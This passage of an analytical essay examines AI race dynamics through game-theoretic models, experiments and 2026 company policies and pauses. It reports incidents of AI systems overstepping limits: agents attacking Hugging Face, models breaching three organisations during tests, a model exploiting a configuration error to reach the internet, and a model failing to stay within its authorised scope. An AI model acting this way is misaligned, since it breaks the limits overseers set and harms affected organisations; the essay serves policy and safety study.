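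But someone would still have to be willing to use a new power to suspend development. A Commerce Secretary with incomplete evidence about one American lab would have to order it to stop while its Chinese rivals carried on. If the suspicion was wrong, the Secretary would have given up part of the country's lead. That mistake would do more harm in a closer race, so the Secretary would probably want more proof before acting.

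## What do models of races say about a competitor that does not fear disaster?

Since at least 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of the race dynamic, which is the pressure to cut corners because a rival may finish first. In most of these models, every competitor wants to avoid a disaster and gives up safety only to win. A malicious lab that wants destruction does not have that reason to be careful. With small changes, the models can show how its rivals would respond.

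### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions cost speed, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

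For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.7 that chose a safety level of 0.3 and so scores 0.4. The winner has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions is worth one point, so if μ is below 1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all. If μ is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

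A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success would be. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, suggests that enmity between companies might be lower than 1 because coming second may not be so bad, or because a disaster might wreck the wider economy that the company depends on.

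In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same choice and pick the same safety level, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected payoff of s, and losing gives it s × (1 − e), so winning is worth s × e more. The team's expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

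s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, they take full precautions.

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams raises their safety level to 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, which reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

### When teams know who is ahead

The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking would give the second team an expected payoff of about s − Δ, and letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

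s = Δ / e

so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.6. If it is only 0.05 ahead, it can afford 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
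| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Information raises the risk in every row. A team that knows nothing can't limit its safety cuts to close races. It would also take the risk in races it would have won easily, so it cuts cautiously. A team that knows a rival is just behind can cut deeply when it makes a difference. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, but weak teams seldom win when capability matters a lot, so the middle figure in the last row is low.

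The leading AI companies now compete under conditions that are dangerous in this model of a race. They are closer to full information about each other than to none, at least for released models, because they can test each other's products. The gaps at the top are also small enough that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed about every seven weeks.

### Adding a malicious rival

Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than another team's success, such as a lab bent on destruction. The results below come from extending their model in the simplest way, by adding a team whose safety level is fixed at zero.

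Suppose a careful team is ahead of the malicious lab by Δ, and both know it. The malicious lab takes no precautions, so its score equals its capability, and the careful team stays in front only if its safety level is below Δ. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level must be just under 0.3. Against an ordinary rival with an enmity of 0.5, it could have been 0.6. The malicious lab therefore raises the chance that the careful team causes a disaster from 40% to 70%, without winning the race itself.

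In the model, replacing an ordinary rival with a malicious lab changes nothing if the ordinary rival's enmity is 1, meaning that it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Such a team will already drop all its precautions to get ahead. Extreme hostility between well-meaning developers therefore does as much damage as one developer's indifference to disaster.

Now suppose neither side knows any capabilities, and both draw them from the same range. The careful team wins if its capability exceeds the malicious lab's by more than s, which happens with probability (1 − s/μ)²/2. If it thinks a hostile win is as bad as a disaster, it chooses s to maximise its chance of winning safely:

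s × (1 − s/μ)² / 2

The best choice is μ/3, or 1 if μ is 3 or more.

| μ | Careful team's safety level | Malicious lab wins | Careful team wins but causes a disaster | Careful team wins safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| 4 | 1 | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 0% | 40% |

When μ is 1, the careful team could reduce the malicious lab's chance of winning to 50% by also taking no precautions, but it would then cause a disaster every time it won. If the careful team took full precautions, it would never win. Cutting some corners raises the chance of a good outcome, but only to 7% at most. When μ is 4 or 10, the careful team does best by taking full precautions, even though it will often lose.

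Some malicious labs would choose a safety level above zero. The mining heir would take precautions for his own sake, because he needs a system that obeys him. If he and the careful team each think the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, their enmity is 1. With μ at 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. This gives a 50% chance of disaster, a 25% chance that the heir gets a system he controls, and a 25% chance that the careful team succeeds.

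Adding ordinary competitors makes it much harder for the heir to win. With five teams, all equally hostile to one another, each has a 20% chance of winning, and the safety level falls to 0.2. The heir's chance of winning with a system he controls drops from 25% to 4%. The chance that one of the others does so also drops, from 25% to 16%, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In this example, more competition mostly replaces the danger from the heir with the danger of an accident.

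### Giving the careful team a head start

The least realistic assumption in these examples is that the malicious lab is as likely to be ahead as its rival. A newcomer starts behind, usually with less compute and less experience. The model can represent this lag by adding points to the careful team's capability.

When μ is 4, a one-point head start for the careful team lowers the malicious lab's chance of winning from 72% to 50%. Full precautions set the careful team back by exactly one point, so the head start cancels out their effect. A three-point head start lowers the malicious lab's chance to about 13%. The careful team takes full precautions in each case. So a developer with a large enough lead can be safe and still probably win, even against a rival that takes no precautions.

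Nobody has measured μ or worked out how many months of progress one point represents, so these percentages can't be used as forecasts. The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a system more useful, and a lab that skipped it might waste months on models that didn't follow instructions. The model also leaves out the possibility that staff or officials could stop a team.

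Each team also chooses only once. A real company can watch its rivals, slow down if they slow down, and speed up again if they don't.

### When one competitor might never stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models the problem they describe.

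In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While at least one firm is still improving its technology, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have.

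Both firms keep going while the risk is small. Once it is large enough, each would prefer to stop if the other did too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, they never go past this point in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own). A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and decide that a bigger lead is not worth the risk of continuing.

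Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Neither firm can tell which type the other is, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational.

The table gives the boundaries between three levels of trust, calculated from the paper's formulas for a case where news of a stop takes an average of two periods to arrive. The third column uses the values behind the paper's diagrams, including a discount rate of 10% per period. According to the paper's text, the rate must be above 25% for those values, so the last column uses 30%.

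| Trust | What rational firms do | Chance that the rival is rational (10% discount rate) | The same (30% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Race until disaster strikes | Below 9% | Below 19% |
| Intermediate | Either stop together at once or race forever | 9% to 17% | 19% to 47% |
| High | Become less likely to race forever as trust grows | Above 17% | Above 47% |

These boundaries are low. In the 10% case, a firm could think its rival was probably crazy and still be willing to stop first. This is because racing is so dangerous in this example, with a disaster after one period on average. For every dollar a firm now earns per period, racing forever is worth about $1.20 and stopping together is worth $10. Stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth about 70 cents, so a firm risks little by stopping first. If the danger were milder or firms were less patient, a firm would need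 more trust in its rival before it stopped.

At least with these inputs, a small chance that a rival is malicious would therefore not stop rational firms from cooperating. If each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will never stop racing, the paper's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 1% in the 30% case and lower in the 10% case.

When trust is low, however, the firms can race to disaster even if no malicious lab exists. Two perfectly rational firms will do so if each is sure enough that the other won't stop. Exaggerated warnings about a ruthless competitor could therefore cause such a race.

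The model probably understates how much trust a firm would need if its rival might be malicious. In the model, a crazy rival takes market share and adds to the shared risk of disaster, but it doesn't use its finished system to seize power. A firm that also feared a coup would lose more by stopping alone. However, the model assumes both firms have equally advanced technology. A malicious newcomer would probably be behind, so the other firm would lose less by stopping for a while.

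#### Why faster news can hurt at first

*Racing to Ruin* finds that firms can stop more easily when they detect each other's decisions sooner, provided both are known to be rational. If one might be crazy, faster detection doesn't always help, because there are two ways for the firms to stop.

The firms could agree to stop on a set date, but each would be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. This is dangerous if confirmation takes a long time, because the cheating firm risks disaster while it waits. Faster confirmation shortens the wait and makes cheating more attractive, so the agreement can collapse.

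Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope that the other would follow. Faster news helps here, because a rational rival would respond sooner.

There can be a range of speeds between these two at which neither method works. In the paper's example, each firm thinks the other has about an 8% chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the firms can stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. A firm is willing to stop first only if news takes less than 0.6 periods.

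So a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse between rivals that deeply distrust each other, while a large one would help. The range in which better monitoring makes matters worse is specific to that example, and firms that trust each other more might never pass through it.

This danger differs from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how close the race is and cannot respond to each other. Here, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which is usually reassuring. A government that wanted to reduce the pressure to race would therefore do better to verify that labs were keeping to an agreement than to publish a more precise ranking of them.

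### Progress that rivals can't see

Real companies can slow down without stopping for good. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by letting two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety research can handle the most advanced AI. Beyond that point, the risk of disaster grows with AI's lead over safety research.

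The firms can either race or pace themselves, which means going no faster than safety research. Which they choose depends on how dangerous racing is compared with two boundaries:

lower boundary = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − g) × α

Here α is how fast a firm's profits grow when it races, and β is how fast they shrink when its rival does. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per period. If the risk from racing is equivalent to a rate below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either pacing or racing. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did.

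Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Funding safety research can therefore slow a race and make the results less dangerous.

This assumes that each firm can see how advanced the other is. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh call the delay before a rival sees a new model L, and show that a firm that secretly races can build up a lead of

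L × (1 − g)

before anyone notices. With a delay of six months and g at one half, this is equivalent to three months of development at full speed. The rival can respond by racing, but the cheat keeps its lead. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

With the constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the discount rate from the example above, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.6 periods. A race would end in disaster after 1.1 periods on average. The example assumes extremely impatient firms, so we can infer little from it about how many months of delay real companies could tolerate.

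If the danger is high enough, the firms can pace themselves however long the delay is, because each fears what its own secret progress might cause. A malicious lab without that fear would race in all these cases. If it never released a model, the delay would never end.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the delay. The evaluators would help careful companies trust each other, but they could reveal a malicious lab's progress only if the lab let them in.

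### More competitors

Both of these models have only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number vary. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

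They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would also affect firms that had dropped out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

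Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of competitors. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. Limits on computing power are therefore a less certain remedy than they appear. A government might do better to have fewer, well-funded labs, though merging labs would also give more power to whoever controlled the merged lab.

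In the same model, a firm that can credibly promise to go slowly persuades its competitors to slow down too, because the race becomes less urgent and they prefer to be safe. A malicious lab that wants destruction does not share that preference, so it would treat the promise as an opportunity.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. It also finds that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't slow them down. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that greater danger makes restraint easier.

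The disagreement stems from different assumptions about what a firm expects its rival to do. If the rival will keep racing regardless, as a competitor known not to fear disaster would, a catastrophe could happen whether or not the firm races, so the size of the catastrophe makes little difference to the firm's decision. If the rival would slow down in response, the firm can reduce the danger by slowing down first, and it has more reason to do so when the danger is greater.

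*Strategic Preemption* proposes well-designed private liability as a deterrent, so that developers would expect to pay for harm their systems caused. This might restrain a reckless lab with investors and assets to lose, but it would do little against an owner who expected to control the courts by the time anyone sued him.

### Racing compared with a common rule

In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. If a common rule set the share of computing power that every lab spent on making AI more capable, at the level best for the three together, the takeoff would last 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

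To stretch 18 months to 69, the rule would have to nearly halt capability research while letting safety research continue. By Gan's formula, each lab's research share would have to fall from 50% to about 0.06%. Halving the share to 25% would delay the end of the takeoff by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and slower labs reach each stage with more of it.

Gan traces the difference to two causes. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning the prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' prospects too. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest also accounts for less of the gap if it is removed after the other cause.

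Most of the inputs are assumptions. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75% all come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how much labs racing this fast might slow down under a common rule, but not whether they would race this fast. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the labs choose to spend half. If the strength stays at its value from the main scenario, they race even faster.

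Several results depend less on the exact numbers. Each lab races harder when there are more labs. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. The White House Accord of September 2026, under which leading companies accepted safety audits, doesn't slow the race in the model because it leaves every lab free to choose its own speed. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk from racing would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

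Gan also finds that if all labs published their research immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the common pace even without a rule. A malicious lab would undo this by reading the others' results and keeping its own secret. Gan acknowledges that real labs would hold some research back and that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

Every lab in Gan's model has something to lose in a catastrophe, so a common rule can leave all of them better off. A lab that wants to cause a catastrophe doesn't have that reason to accept the rule and would have to be forced to comply.

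## Do real developers take less care when rivals press them?

The race models assume that developers give up safety when a rival is close. Researchers can test this assumption by putting volunteers into an artificial race or by looking at how AI companies have behaved.

### Volunteers in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds.

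The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round, either 2 or 2.4 for choosing Unsafe and 0.6 or 1 for choosing Safe, depending on the rival's choice.

At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, had a 40% chance of a setback. Losers kept their small round payments and faced no risk.

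The table applies these rules to players who make the same choice in all nine rounds, and shows their average points.

| Maximum risk | Both choose Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, it is better to match the rival's choice, so a player who copied the rival at those levels could just be playing sensibly.

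Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, meaning that they published them before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected a person's general appetite for gambling to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The researchers then added the 10% version, in which people did choose Unsafe more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's own test statistics and regressions point this way.)

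The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses that the researchers devised after the preregistered tests failed, so they are weaker evidence until someone repeats them. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with a coefficient of 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) after also accounting for the player's opening move. A coefficient of 0.64 multiplies the odds by 1.9, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. With the preregistered type of regression, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

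The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Each step of lead made players less likely to choose Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048) in one full model and −0.238 (p = 0.113) in the other. These coefficients apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding the first model's other terms brings the coefficient close to zero if only the rival had just chosen Unsafe, and makes it slightly positive if the player had. So falling behind seems to have made players more likely to choose Unsafe when both had just chosen Safe, and to have had little effect otherwise.

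Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Online volunteers may also choose differently from executives who answer to boards, lawyers and investors.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the game with seven language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. The human players' rate was 56%.

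Some players were therefore nearly five times as likely as others to take the risk, even with the same rules and prizes. This suggests that competition alone doesn't determine how careful a developer will be.

The effect of falling behind also depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

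It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding thoroughly only on a small model that wasn't one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The study is also exploratory, and we can learn little about a real company from a model playing one in a short game.

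### What the companies changed in their policies

A change in OpenAI's policy fits the race dynamic well. In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

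Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Both policies make a company's caution depend on its rivals. OpenAI's provision depends on what a rival does, much as the volunteers copied each other. Anthropic's depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

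California's SB 53 could also explain Anthropic's change. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company might hesitate to promise a pause that the state could enforce. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53. Anthropic could presumably have kept the pledge in its own policy and left it out of the SB 53 framework.

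The cost of pausing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so a pause was becoming much more expensive. But much of that cost also comes from competition, because customers can only leave for a better model if another developer has one.

A weaker pledge doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. The new policy relies on a roadmap of goals that Anthropic can change, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists those it has completed or substantially modified. One goal was to automate the search for ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards, and to do it at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic says it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

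### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, both companies slowed down several times.

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring took about 20% more compute and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It doesn't seem to have published the new version by December.

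On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

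On 20 September one of OpenAI's models used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

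OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said the company was still holding the model back.

On 30 November Anthropic announced the longest delay, putting off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company first wanted better alignment and better security for its weights. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

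| Step in 2026 | Length | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, announced 31 August | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, 20 September | 11 days | A model reaches the internet |
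| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Still shelved on 18 November | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, announced 30 November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

### Do the pauses count against the race dynamic?

OpenAI stopped training its best models two days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and didn't start again for another nine days. This pause counts against a simple version of the racing argument, in which a company under pressure never gives up speed for safety.

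But the pauses sacrificed little progress. OpenAI's two stops add up to about 25 days, or about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's six weeks amount to 1.6 points at that rate, or 3.3 at the faster rate METR estimated for Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also close to the seven weeks that a typical model has held the record. However, he admits that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

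Most of the pauses also followed incidents. A company whose agents have broken into other firms has to worry about lawsuits, its reputation and the attention of lawmakers, so even a monopolist would probably have stopped. The pauses show that an accident can outweigh competitive pressure for a few weeks, but not whether the companies were careful enough beforehand or whether rushing helped cause the accidents.

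OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses would want a model that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI's permanent changes may be better evidence of care than its pauses. It now requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, and it has built a system that can stop a model's work within 35 seconds. OpenAI admits that its new safety measures slow its releases, and they will keep doing so after the publicity has faded.

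#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition makes developers less careful, because no incident forced it. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. It also says it fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

But some of this work helps Anthropic compete. Better security makes its model weights harder to steal, and a theft could quickly erase its lead.

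Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Its Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November. If Anthropic gained nothing for six weeks and then continued at METR's estimated 29 points a year, it would gain almost 26 points in a year, compared with 15 at its old rate. The delay is therefore consistent with the February policy, which allowed a pause when Anthropic was well ahead.

Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested other explanations. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky because an employee would expose it. A third suggested that American companies were less worried about Chinese labs now that distillation had become harder. None offered inside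 evidence.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and we can't tell from one day's price whether investors liked the delay itself. But the rise suggests that a leading company can slow down a little without frightening its shareholders.

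Another part of the announcement is evidence of the race dynamic. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one, but Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, presents this gap as a sign of pressure from investors and the race. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. But he chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest he recommends, so a different view of the danger can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that he would accept a longer wait if his competitors had to accept it too.

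#### Rivals that push each other to be more careful

Competition can also increase care. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. According to him, those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account of his company's influence.

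In at least one public case, rivalry seems to have encouraged developers to make a promise and then made it harder to keep. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI quickly promised to match it. But thezvi writes that the companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have valuable methods to protect.

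### What this means for a malicious lab

A malicious lab could provoke its rivals into taking less care, but only if they knew about it. The volunteers saw each other's last move before choosing their own, and OpenAI's provision applies when another developer releases a dangerous system. A lab that released nothing would give its competitors no reason to take less care, unless rumours about it frightened them.

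Careless leaders would also leave a malicious lab less to gain from being careless itself. OpenAI's monitoring gives a rough idea of how much that might be. Suppose a malicious lab had the same compute as OpenAI but did no monitoring, and that the 20% overhead applied to everything OpenAI did. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lab would gain

12 × ln(1.2) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.2 months

or about five weeks. If its rivals also paused for six weeks and it didn't, it would gain 11 weeks in all. That is less than the four to eight months by which followers have usually trailed the leaders, so a malicious lab that was already close could benefit, but a typical newcomer would still be behind. The mining heir couldn't safely save all of that time anyway, because he needs to keep control of his system. If the leaders gave up their monitoring and pauses, even this advantage would disappear.

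The leaders' carelessness would also make an accidental disaster more likely, even with no malicious lab. In the illustration that multiplied four chances, a malicious lab had a 0.5% chance of winning. If careless leaders halved its chance of finishing first, its chance of winning would fall to 0.25%. But that benefit would disappear if their carelessness also raised the chance of an accidental disaster by 0.25 percentage points.

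## If careful developers slow down, does a malicious lab win?

People who worry about AI accidents often still oppose slowing down, because they expect someone worse to win. Their argument has four premises:

- a developer with worse aims exists or soon will;
- it would keep going if careful developers slowed down;
- it could take the lead in the time they gave up;
- its victory would be worse than the dangers of racing.

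The argument fails if any one of these is false.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in Situational Awareness (2024). He argued that "the free world's very survival" depends on reaching superintelligence before China, whose rulers could use it to conquer other countries and make their own rule permanent.

Officials and executives have reasoned similarly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also cites OpenAI's claim that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage". In November 2026 Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and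 undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he also wants companies to slow down.

These writers mostly have the Chinese state in mind. Aschenbrenner expects China to compete by building more power stations and data centres than America and by stealing American labs' methods, or even the weights of their finished models. A malicious lab that obeyed the law couldn't steal either, and very few private organisations could build more than the leading labs. The argument about China may therefore not apply to such a lab.

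Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They describe their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. In their example, two countries that hold back get 3 points each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

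Whether the real race looks like this depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose two equally matched developers value victory at 1, a disaster at −D, and a world without AGI at 0. Whoever builds AGI causes a disaster with probability q. If the rival has stopped, racing is worth

(1 − q) − q × D

This is positive only if q is below 1/(1 + D). Racing is worthwhile at any risk below 50% if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, but only below 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above that level, each developer would rather stop if the other does too, so a treaty between them would need good verification more than heavy penalties.

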